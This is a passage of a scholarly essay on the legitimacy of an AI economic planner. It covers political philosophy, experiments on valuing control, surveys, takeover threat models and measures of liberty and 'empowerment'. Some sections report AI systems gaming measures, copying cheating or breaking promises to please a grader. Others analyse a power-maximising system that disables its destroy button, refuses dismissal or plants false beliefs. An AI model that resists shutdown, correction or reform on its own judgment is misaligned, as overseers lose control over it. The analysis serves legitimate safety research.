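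### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

People who dislike the word "domination" may still ask what entitles the planner to decide. In his work on democracy, the philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. He denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule the rest, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy.

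A court can appoint a guardian to manage the affairs of someone who has severe dementia, but not those of a competent woman just because her accountant would certainly invest her money better. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a benevolent AI placing the whole human race under such a guardianship because it makes smarter and faster decisions than people do. By the ordinary legal standard, that would justify asking for the AI's advice but not making it our guardian.

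But Estlund can't simply leave everyone alone, because a government has to make some decisions for everybody, such as whether to have a carbon tax. He requires that the justification for political power be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, a term that excludes views that are unreasonable in certain ways. Reasonable people disagree about who counts as a moral expert, so rule by experts fails this requirement even if the experts would make the best decisions. Democracy can pass if it makes better decisions than a coin toss would and does so in a way that no qualified person can object to.

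An AI planner might avoid some of the usual objections to rule by experts. When John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people, critics could say that the educated would favour their own class, but an AI planner would not belong to any social class. Its record in preventing shortages would also be easier to check than a philosopher's claim to wisdom. But being good at preventing shortages would not qualify it to decide whether preventing them matters more than keeping Sunday as a day of rest, and people who agreed that its record was excellent could still disagree about that.

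In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that most theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens can follow a minister's reasons, or at least find someone who can. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements, including accountability and non-domination, and finds that it structurally fails four. Better institutions might repair two of these failures. But citizens still couldn't understand the authority's reasons, and its greater ability would permanently put them in its power. Rost thinks these two failures call for new theory.

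The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority requires less understanding from the people who obey. He held that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient may rightly obey a doctor whose reasoning she can't follow. Rost objects that people must be able to judge how well the authority is doing, and that a big enough gap in ability would threaten that too. This is a serious problem for a superintelligence. A planner that sets fertilizer taxes is more like the doctor, since fishermen can see for themselves whether the river has recovered.

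Patients can also change doctors. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorization among relative equals, and that deference to a supposedly superintelligent judge would become unconditional because nobody would feel qualified to resist it. This could happen even if citizens had a legal right to overrule the planner.

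Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider two complaints against letting experts decide what values to give an AI. One is that the experts would have illegitimate authority over other people, and the other is that they would illegitimately coerce them. They find the coercion complaint more promising, but it succeeds only if AI systems coerce their users and a democratic process could justify that coercion while experts could not. A planner that can close a shop clearly coerces people, though it is doubtful that a chatbot does.

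Richard Arneson rejects this line of thought. In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), he argues that the best form of government is the one with the best results. A vote is a small amount of power over other people, and he thinks no one has a basic right to such power. A parent's authority over a child is justified by what it does for the child, and Arneson would judge political authority the same way. In his view, if an autocracy produced better results than a democracy over the long run, people should prefer the autocracy.

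Arneson's view is harder to dismiss than it may sound. If the planner would prevent 10,000 children's deaths a year that the elected government would not, telling the parents that their children died under a legitimate procedure seems a poor defence. Estlund could answer that the voters ought to adopt the planner's policies and are making a terrible mistake if they don't, but that their mistake gives nobody a right to take over. Some people will find that answer principled and others will find it appalling, probably depending partly on the number of deaths. Few would abolish elections to prevent ten deaths a year, but many would at least suspend them to prevent a million.

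The results Arneson has in mind are also much broader than a planner's score. They include how well people's moral rights are protected, and they extend far into the future, so a planner that ruled well for thirty years and badly for the next hundred would fail his test. Democracies have some practical advantages here. Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because hungry people can vote and journalists can report on the hunger. On Arneson's view, the planner would need to do better than democracy over the long run, and people would need good grounds for believing that it would. If it met those conditions, he would have no objection to its rule, even if people were as subject to it as a slave is to a kindly master.

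### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain and believe that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of it. If so, how a life feels from inside can't be the only thing that makes it good, and a planner that maximised reported satisfaction would be maximising the wrong thing.

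Later experiments weakened this argument. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could either stay or return to their real life.

| What students learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing | 46% |
| They were rich artists living in Monaco | 50% |

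If people cared above all about reality, far more should have left the machine, especially for a life in Monaco. De Brigard suggested that many people prefer whatever life they have now. This status quo bias would also explain why people refuse to enter the machine in Nozick's version.

Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias. In a version close to Nozick's, 84 percent of participants chose reality. When he asked others to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine, so that neither option was more familiar, only 45 percent chose reality. Much of the original reaction therefore seems to come from something other than a considered judgment about what makes life good. But nearly half still chose reality for the stranger, and almost no one should have if feelings were all that mattered to people.

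Nozick's less famous "result machine" is a closer model of a planned society than his experience machine, because people under an AI planner would have real friends and bake real bread. The result machine would produce in the world any result that you would have produced yourself. Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". A planner that cured diseases and designed cities while people watched would be a result machine for a whole society. Some of those people might reasonably care more about the cure than about who found it.

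De Brigard's result also applies to the choice of whether to accept an AI planner. People who govern themselves may refuse one partly because it is unfamiliar. Their grandchildren, having grown up with a planner, may refuse to return to self-government for the same reason, so neither refusal would prove that one arrangement is better.

Krook goes further than Nozick and claims that no reward can make up for losing one's autonomy. He recalls that defenders of American slavery described the slaves as happy, and that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's reply is a good reason not to judge people's happiness by how they appear. But Krook also says that people without freedom can't be truly happy, which is doubtful and also unnecessary, because the argument about the kindly master is supposed to work even if the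 slave enjoys every day of his life.

### What people give up to stay in control

Economists have tried to measure whether people value making their own decisions, apart from the results. This is difficult because people who keep control usually also expect better results from it. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found a way to separate these two reasons for keeping control in "The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights" (2014).

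Their participants played in pairs. One player, the principal, could choose a project herself or let the other player, the agent, choose it. Whoever chose also decided how much to spend on effort, which raised the chance of success. The principal had to state the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the decision. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

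Keeping control and delegating also each amounted to a lottery, with a given chance of a given amount of money. Later in the experiment, the same people saw the two lotteries with no decision rights attached and said how much guaranteed money each was worth to them. If they had cared only about money, the two values should have matched. On average, they valued the lottery from delegating 16.7 percent more. For example, a typical participant might have treated the two options as equal during the game, then valued the lottery from keeping control at $10 and the one from delegating at $11.67, which means she had been willing to give up $1.67 to decide for herself.

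Justin Buffat, Matthias Praxmarer and Matthias Sutter used the same method and also found a premium, among both individuals and teams. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Participants gave up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to bet on themselves.

The reason for the premium matters a good deal when the planner is an AI. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to distinguish a taste for making choices, a taste for power over others, and a dislike of having others interfere in one's own outcome. The dislike of interference explained the most. If people mainly resent another person's will, they may mind an AI planner less than a human one, as Sparks and Jayaram would predict. But they might see the AI as another will too. None of these experiments can show which is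 true, because the rival for control was always a person.

People may be satisfied with only a little control over an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked participants to forecast students' test scores, either by themselves or with a statistical model. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. The designers of an AI planner might therefore win people over with modest concessions, and people might accept a token say without noticing how little it changed.

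The sums in all these experiments were small and the decisions lasted minutes, so we can't infer from a 16.7 percent premium on a laboratory lottery what people would give up to keep their parliament. But the premium does give a defender of Arneson's view a reason to count control among the results.

### What people say about government by AI

In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain and 75 percent in China, while 69 percent of people in Britain and 60 percent in the United States were against.

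In a newer survey, from June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in the United States what role, if any, AI should play in various activities. Most said it should have no role at all in decisions about how to govern the country, though large majorities accepted a role for it in forecasting the weather and developing medicines.

The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show that opinion changed between 2021 and 2025. "Giving seats to an AI" prompts people to compare it with the politicians they have, and someone who says yes may only be expressing a low opinion of parliament. The Pew question doesn't mention politicians. Neither survey covered an AI with a proven record, or whether voters could later dismiss it. For the planner scenario, it would be more useful to ask people whether they would accept a definite gain, such as incomes 20 percent higher, if it meant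 they could never vote the planner out.

An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) comes closer to separating results from the right to decide. They asked 572 people to judge different ways for the European Union to make decisions. Participants considered the existing institutions the most democratic. They rated a combination of AI and elected politicians about as highly as politicians alone on process and outcomes. They tended to see an AI that decided alone as illegitimate. So these participants accepted AI in government as long as politicians still had a part in the decisions.

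Surveys can't settle whether Estlund or Arneson is right, because a majority can be wrong about what it is owed. For centuries most people probably thought that kings had a right to rule. Opinion still matters to both philosophers, though. For Arneson, a planner that most people resent will produce worse results, since they will evade its rules and take less satisfaction in what it gives them. Estlund's requirement concerns what people could reasonably reject, and someone who rejects the planner may have a good reason that its designers never considered. Somebody would therefore have to ask people why they object, as well as count how many do. Sparrow (2026), in *Slaves to the algorithms*, adds that citizens often can't contest a decision made with AI because its reasons are inscrutable. A person who can't find out why the planner closed her shop can't easily judge whether her objection is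 a good one.

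## How people could lose the power to correct the planner

Most complaints about an AI planner would be less serious if people could change it. Suppose a country adopts one with safeguards. Parliament can rewrite the objective function by a simple majority, courts hear appeals, and an official can switch the system off. The country could still lose the ability to use these safeguards, even if nobody repeals them.

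### When the repairs need repairing

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives the best-known account of how this might happen. It describes many AI systems running companies, police forces and ministries, but most of the argument also applies to a single planner. Trial and error works well when the results are soon visible, and AI makes it far more powerful because a machine can try many more things. This helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. Christiano contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, and increasing people's wealth on paper with increasing their real control over resources.

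Christiano expects that people will be able to patch flawed measures for a while. Suppose the planner rewards the police for lower reported crime, and burglary reports fall because the police have made the reporting form much longer. Somebody notices, and the government adds a survey of victims so that the figures track actual crime again.

After a few thousand patches, though, nobody understands how they interact. The government asks AI systems to propose new patches and keeps those that reduce complaints, so it is now judging the patches by a proxy too. A patch that prevents burglaries will reduce complaints, but so will one that convinces victims that complaining is pointless. To design a check on the complaint figures, someone would have to understand the system well enough to know what to check.

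Eventually, what Christiano calls "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" resist reform. Suppose a minister proposes a change that would lower reported safety for two years. A system that has learned to keep reported safety high will work against the proposal, as it would against anything else that lowered the figure, even if it has no hostility to the minister or wish for power.

Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers could disagree about whether the machines' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. But in the discussion below the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would get AI to do what they intended well enough to avoid catastrophe.

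### Whether people would notice in time

Critics of the essay point to an experiment by the mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented a practical way to solve large planning problems. In the early 1950s he used a computer to plan his diet, and the plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. The critics think people usually try a new technique on everything, find out where it fails, and stop using it there.

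But Dantzig's computer only gave advice, its mistakes were obviously absurd, such as recommending a huge amount of vinegar, and he could still cook without it. A planner would carry out its own decisions, and its mistakes would be harder to spot. Defenders of Christiano's account add that it applies only once AI does most of the work in the economy, which has never happened. That is a fair reply to the example of Dantzig's diet, but it also means that history offers little direct evidence for the account.

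The critics also said in 2019 that they saw no sign of the process beginning. That objection is weaker now that Vaid has found AI agents copying each other's cheating, and Højmark and colleagues have found a model breaking promises to please its grader. But people were able to detect that the AI systems in those experiments were gaming their measures, and the results don't show that people were losing the ability to do anything about it.

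Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objects more generally that economists have studied agency problems in great detail and haven't found that cleverer agents are worse for the people who employ them. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the losses are still modest. Hanson finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in step with gains. If an agent produces 100 for you and keeps 10, one who produces 200 might keep 20, which leaves you with 180 instead of 90. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better by choosing less capable ministers.

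Hanson seems right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. But a child ruler can replace a chancellor, and other adults at court will mention that the treasury is empty. Economists usually assume in their models that someone will enforce the contract and that the employer can refuse to sign it. Under an economy-wide planner, there would be no other planner to hire, and the courts might depend on the planner's own records.

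Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, doubted that a society could stay partly in control. He argued that people would use the AI systems that still mostly did what they wanted to repair the others, or, if they had lost the power to do that, would lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that things would probably get worse quickly, but said he had focused on the earlier period because it was the last one in which people could act. Both assumed very rapid progress in AI. With a planner that stayed just capable enough to set fertilizer taxes, people might live comfortably for much longer without being able to correct it.

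### Why people might keep a planner they regret

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, uses electricity as an analogy to explain why people who saw the problem wouldn't simply fix it. If researchers showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the network and some would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would turn it off.

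The official with the planner's off switch would be in a similar position. If she used it, nobody would receive wages the next day, and hospitals wouldn't know which medicines were coming. The people who knew how to run freight or payroll without the planner would have retired, and the colleges that trained them would have closed for lack of students. The switch would still work, but each year, using it might do more harm than keeping the planner for another year. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to Clarke that this dependence, along with resistance from the AI systems, was his main reason to expect people to get stuck.

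Farming may be a precedent. Clarke cites evidence that early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, though researchers disagree about some of it. Farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours. After some generations they had too many people to feed by hunting, and had probably forgotten many of the skills it required.

Clarke also compares the process to the colonisation of New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Trade with the British made individual tribes better off, and a tribe that refused to trade risked facing its neighbours' muskets without any of its own. But the British also acquired land through these deals, including more than 30 percent of the country in 1848 for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, the British turned to confiscation and war. The example shows how a people can lose control through a series of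 bargains that each looked sensible. The comparison fits a benevolent planner less well, because the British wanted the land for themselves.

People have recovered from bad targets before. New York's police used a system called CompStat, which tracked crime figures and influenced officers' careers, and officers began to leave crimes out of the records. Researchers found out partly by interviewing officers. A police department contains thousands of people who know what happened, and some of them will eventually talk. Clarke worries that AI systems would be harder to question. Shah answered that researchers can inspect the inside of an AI system far more easily than a person's head. But he conceded that a single system that replaced an institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution.

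### When the state no longer needs its people

People could also lose control of a planner they fully understood, if the government no longer had much reason to listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the police. In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. The paper suggests that this need for people may matter even more than elections, and that we tend to overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

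Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and the other $20 from companies run by AI. A tax strike that halved what people paid would cost it $40. If AI did nearly all the work and people supplied only $10, the same strike would cost it $5. The government could also ignore a protest more safely if machines did the policing, because human officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

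People could lose the power to correct the planner without anybody abolishing elections. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. In the relative case, crime could fall and public services improve while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant. This is very close to the planner scenario. All the indicators could rise while people lost influence, because none of them measures influence.

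Some obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If people lost their wages to AI, a government could tax the machines and pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but the government would then support its citizens instead of relying on their taxes. A citizen who organised a protest would be opposing her only source of income. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of power.

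Their best evidence comes from "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or similar sources and need little tax from their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but researchers disagree about why. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began to keep most of the profits.

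Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A democracy that voted to adopt an AI planner would probably start out more like Norway than like Saudi Arabia. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay income tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state barely needs its people. Retired people are a more encouraging case, since they do little paid work and still have a great deal of political influence. However, they share their elections and courts with workers, and nobody knows how well those institutions would keep working if everyone were retired.

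Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one leave out conflict. These accounts describe many processes that make the problem worse and none that slow it down, so in them society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised for and against new technologies and changed how those technologies developed. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

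This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But strikes succeed when employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need would fade. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if people resist early, while they still do much of the work. A benevolent planner makes early resistance less likely, because few people will strike while it is raising incomes and shortening hospital queues.

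### Tilting the formula

Even if a planner remained easy to change, the wrong people might change it. Parson regards capture as the biggest risk to the objective function. Control of the process that sets Max's goal would be a larger prize than any of the monopolies Max is meant to curb. Parson writes that anyone who could tilt Max's decisions even slightly would have unprecedented power to get rich or to shape society to their own vision. People might not notice this manipulation, because Max would look like a "seemingly objective, neutral artifact".

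A small change in one estimate could be worth a lot to an industry and be hard to challenge. Suppose honest scientists' estimates of the damage from a tonne of fertilizer range from $120 to $180, and Max charges $150. A manufacturer gets a sympathetic expert onto the panel, and the charge drops to $135. On ten million tonnes a year, buyers and sellers of fertilizer save $150 million, and nobody can prove that the new number is wrong. A $150 million subsidy passed by a legislature would have appeared in a budget, and a journalist could have found out who proposed it.

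Companies already spend heavily to influence rules that affect them. Clarke notes that Facebook spent about $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. Companies could gain enough from influencing a planner for the whole economy to justify spending far more. Parson's proposal to let voters set only four broad numbers would help, since no discount rate favours one fertilizer company over another. But companies could still try to influence the many technical steps between those numbers and a price, such as the estimate of damage to a river.

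Making the planner easier to correct also makes it easier for a faction to capture. A formula that nobody can change can't be captured, but any procedure that lets citizens fix a mistake also gives a faction a way to introduce one. If it succeeded, it might then make further changes harder, leaving voters with errors that benefit the faction.

### Experiments in living

To correct the planner, people also need some idea of what would be better. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that they get it from "experiments in living". Nobody knows in advance which ways of life are good, so people should be free to try unusual ones at their own risk, and others can learn from the results.

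Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He thought there would be little case for liberty if anybody could know everything, including what people will want in the future. Since nobody can, he argued, a freedom that only one person in a million uses may benefit the rest more than a freedom that everybody uses. This argument goes further than his one about prices, because a planner could know where every tonne of tin was and still not know what people would come to value. If a planner removed a freedom that almost nobody used, its score would hardly change, even though someone could have used that freedom to make a discovery.

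Parson worries that a planner could stop such experiments without forbidding them. New social and political ideas often begin with frustration. If Max innovated so easily and reliably that people had little to be dissatisfied with, they might stop coming up with their own ideas, and society could lose some of its ability to change itself.

In 1844, for example, weavers and other workers in Rochdale, in the north of England, opened a shop. They were poor, and local shopkeepers often sold adulterated food. Their shop sold pure flour and shared its profits with its customers, and it became a model for the cooperative movement around the world. A good planner would have given Rochdale pure flour at a fair price, and the weavers would have had much less reason to start a shop.

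They would probably have preferred the flour, and leaving people hungry in the hope that they will invent something would be perverse. People in a rich society would also still disagree about religion, noise and how to bring up children, so a planner couldn't remove all conflict. Parson's worry is more convincing for changes in how an economy is organised, where a planner would do most to remove the usual reasons for complaint.

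A defender can reply that a planner could deliberately run better experiments than Mill's. People who join a commune differ from those who don't, so it is hard to tell whether the commune made them happy. A planner could offer a four-day week in fifty randomly chosen towns, compare them with fifty others, and have a fairly reliable answer within a few years. It could also test ideas that no individual can try alone, such as a new kind of pension.

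This would be an advantage for questions that can be answered with the score. But the planner would both choose which ideas to try and judge the results by its own objective function. Suppose one town wanted to work less, earn less and spend its afternoons singing. If its income fell and its reported satisfaction stayed the same, the planner would record a failure and end the experiment, even if the townspeople had discovered something they wouldn't willingly give up. Mill's experimenters, by contrast, could carry on with a way of life that everyone else considered a failure.

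The planner could leave some towns alone and let people move there. Parson suggests something like the reverse as a way of introducing Max, starting with small groups, such as religious communities or political experimenters, that choose to let it manage their trade with one another. Trade between the planned and unplanned economies would raise the same problem as black markets, so Max would need some control over it. A planner would therefore have a reason to keep the free towns small or isolated, and that reason would grow stronger as the towns became more attractive.

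### What governments have handed over

By late 2026, governments had not gone nearly this far. They mostly used AI to give advice, draft documents and help with narrow decisions about individuals. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write and amend its laws. That June, the country's prime minister announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations.

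Some uses of AI are closer to the decisions a planner would make. In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary. A human clinician must make any refusal, but the companies receive a share of the money they save. Those savings are easy to measure, while the harm to a patient who goes without treatment may take years to appear.

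Albania went furthest, at least in title, when it made an AI called Diella a minister. In December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest, on suspicion of rigging tenders. An AI minister depends on the honesty of the people who build and run it, though the case doesn't show that anybody tampered with Diella.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how hard it can be to correct even a very simple system. The scheme, which began in 2015, used arithmetic rather than AI. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year to check whether she had received too much welfare. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have cheated. Welfare lawyers, journalists and people who had received debt letters spent about three years trying to stop the scheme,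 although any accountant could have confirmed the mistake. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund more than A$700 million. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

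## Whether liberty can be built into an AI planner

The people who stopped Robodebt relied on courts and newspapers that the scheme didn't control. An AI planner's designers could try to build in similar protection from the start. They could make liberty part of the objective function, forbid the planner to violate rights, leave most decisions to the public, or refuse to put a single planner in charge. This is the best reply to the claim because it accepts that liberty matters and treats its loss as a fault that better design could fix. But the would-be baker wanted non-interference, non-domination and self-determination, so she could still object to a design that gave her only one of them.

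### Counting options

To put liberty in the objective function, designers need a number for it. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), proposed three rules for comparing the freedom that different sets of options give a person:

- Someone with only one option has the same freedom whatever that option is.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
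- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set gives more freedom.

Together, these harmless-sounding rules allow only one way to rank freedom, which is to count the options. Suppose the options are the jobs of baker, nurse, driver and clerk. By the first rule, a person who can only be a baker is as free as one who can only be a nurse. If both can also be drivers, they are still equally free by the third rule, so baker-or-driver ties with nurse-or-driver. Likewise, adding nurse to both driver and clerk shows that nurse-or-driver ties with nurse-or-clerk. All pairs therefore tie, and by the second rule any pair beats any single job. Repeating these steps extends the result to sets of every size.

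A planner that used this count could close every bakery and make up for it with two new brands of toothpaste. The third rule causes part of the trouble. If one traveller has only a train and another has only a blue bus, they tie. If both are then offered a red bus, they still tie under the rule, although one can now choose between a train and a bus and the other only between two buses. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) points out in *Freedom of choice* that Pattanaik and Xu saw this weakness themselves.

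Klemisch-Ahlert also objects that the first rule would count a well-fed life with freedom of thought and movement as one option, and starvation under severe restrictions as one option too. Designers could give important options more weight, but people would disagree about the weights. Klemisch-Ahlert proves that the only comparisons that hold under all possible weights are those where one set of options contains everything in the other. Without agreed weights, a planner could therefore determine that closing the bakeries reduces freedom, but not whether a new option makes up for it.

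Another approach is to measure the range of the options. Suppose someone can work 20 hours a week for $20,000 a year or 40 hours for $40,000. On Klemisch-Ahlert's range measure, a 30-hour job at $30,000 adds no freedom, because it lies between the other two. This solves the toothpaste problem, but the 30-hour job may be the only one that lets a father collect his children from school. The method also requires a numerical scale for everything that matters about an option, and Klemisch-Ahlert admits that this would be very difficult for things like self-respect.

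### Measuring people's power

AI researchers have tried to measure how much people can make happen, which some of them call "empowerment". An early version, from 2005, measured how strongly a person's actions could influence the state of the world. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals instead. A person's power is

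W = log₂(sum of V^ζ)

where V is the probability that she would reach a certain goal if she had it, and the sum covers every goal she might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. The unit is the bit, and a free choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, is worth nothing, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

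Suppose the laboratory technician could keep her job, open a bakery or become a nurse.

| What the planner does | Chance of reaching each goal (technician, baker, nurse) | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all three open | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Grants half of bakery licences, by lottery | 1, 0.5, 1 | 2.25 | 1.17 bits |
| Bans new bakeries | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 bit |

The planner doesn't need to know whether she wants to bake. It would count the ban as a loss even if she had never thought of baking, so it couldn't raise this score by talking her out of it. That is an advantage over a satisfaction score, which the planner could raise that way. In a small simulation, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase the power of one simulated person who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way,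 without knowing where the person wanted to go.

Their analysis suggests that such a system would also offer people plenty of options but not an overwhelming number. In one example, where people give the wrong order a tenth of the time, it would ask them to confirm an order once before carrying it out. It would also make binding promises, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do. If the planner had promised never to close a bakery without a hearing, the baker could safely borrow money for a second oven. Such promises go some way towards non-domination, though the planner would still decide which ones to make.

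The planner also has to combine everyone's power into one score. With the basic settings, it tries to reduce the total of 1/X across the population, where X is the sum inside a person's logarithm. If it takes away someone's last choice between two certain outcomes, her 1/X rises from 0.5 to 1. Giving more options to one other person who already had two can't make up for that, because his 1/X would fall by less than 0.5. But if the planner gave two such people eight options each, their combined 1/X would fall by 0.75, and the score would improve.

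Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, calculate how much protection a stronger aversion to inequality, set by a parameter ξ, would provide. If k other people start with one bit of power each, their gains can't make up for one person's loss of her last bit as long as k is no greater than 2^ξ − 1. The basic setting of 1 therefore protects her against only one other person. To protect her against a million, ξ would have to be about 20, and the planner's decisions would then depend almost entirely on how they affected its least powerful citizens. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it as a way to give everyone a minimum of individual rights.

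### Is the measure of power another proxy?

Trivial options can distort a measure of liberty in bits, because the bits from independent choices add up. If the technician can choose among three careers and 1,024 wallpapers, her careers give her 1.58 bits and her wallpapers 10. A planner could assign her a career, triple the number of wallpapers and leave her total unchanged. Designers could leave wallpaper off the list of goals, but then they would be deciding which of her possible goals matter. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen list, or the wrong level of detail, could lead the system into "wishful thinking".

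Heitzig and Potham also expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which full maximisation might drive to undesirable levels. This is the proxy failure that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described. To reduce the risk, they would have the system maximise only "softly", favouring high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. That may help, but people still wouldn't know what the measure had missed.

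The measure poses a more serious problem for self-determination. Heitzig and Potham consider a system that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most of the cases they analyse, it disables the destroy button, because people who destroyed it would lose its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless it predicts that people will use the buttons too often or calculates that they depend on it too much. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals, though Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for this.

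A planner that maximised people's power could therefore refuse to let them dismiss it, on the grounds that they would be less powerful without it. It might be right, but citizens who would rather run their own affairs, even badly, would still have lost something that a high score can't make up for. Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could also measure the power of groups to reach shared goals, which could include dismissing the planner. Self-government would then count towards the score, but enough gains elsewhere, such as better hospitals, could still outweigh it.

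### Two readers and one book

If a planner's score shouldn't trade liberty off against hospitals, designers could give each person the final say over certain private matters. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, mentions the colour of your own walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. These are your business, even though a majority may have strong views about them.

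A planner would presumably also follow the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. Sen proved that no consistent ranking of outcomes can always respect both ideas, even if only two people each have one private matter. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom Econlib calls Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd. Prude wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it.

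| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, that is Prude's business. He would rather not, so "nobody" is better than "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, that is Lewd's business. He wants to, so "Lewd" is better than "nobody".
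3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" is better than "Lewd".

"Prude" therefore beats "Lewd", "Lewd" beats "nobody", and "nobody" beats "Prude". Every outcome loses to another, so the planner has no best outcome to aim for.

To prove the result in general, suppose one person has the final say between outcomes w and x, and another between y and z. The first prefers w to x, the second prefers y to z, and both prefer x to y and z to w. Their rights put w above x and y above z, while the Pareto principle puts x above y and z above w, so the combined ranking is circular. Yet each person's own preferences are consistent. From best to worst, the first ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. If the two pairs share an outcome, preferences like those of Prude and Lewd produce a circle of three outcomes. If both people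 have the final say over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree.

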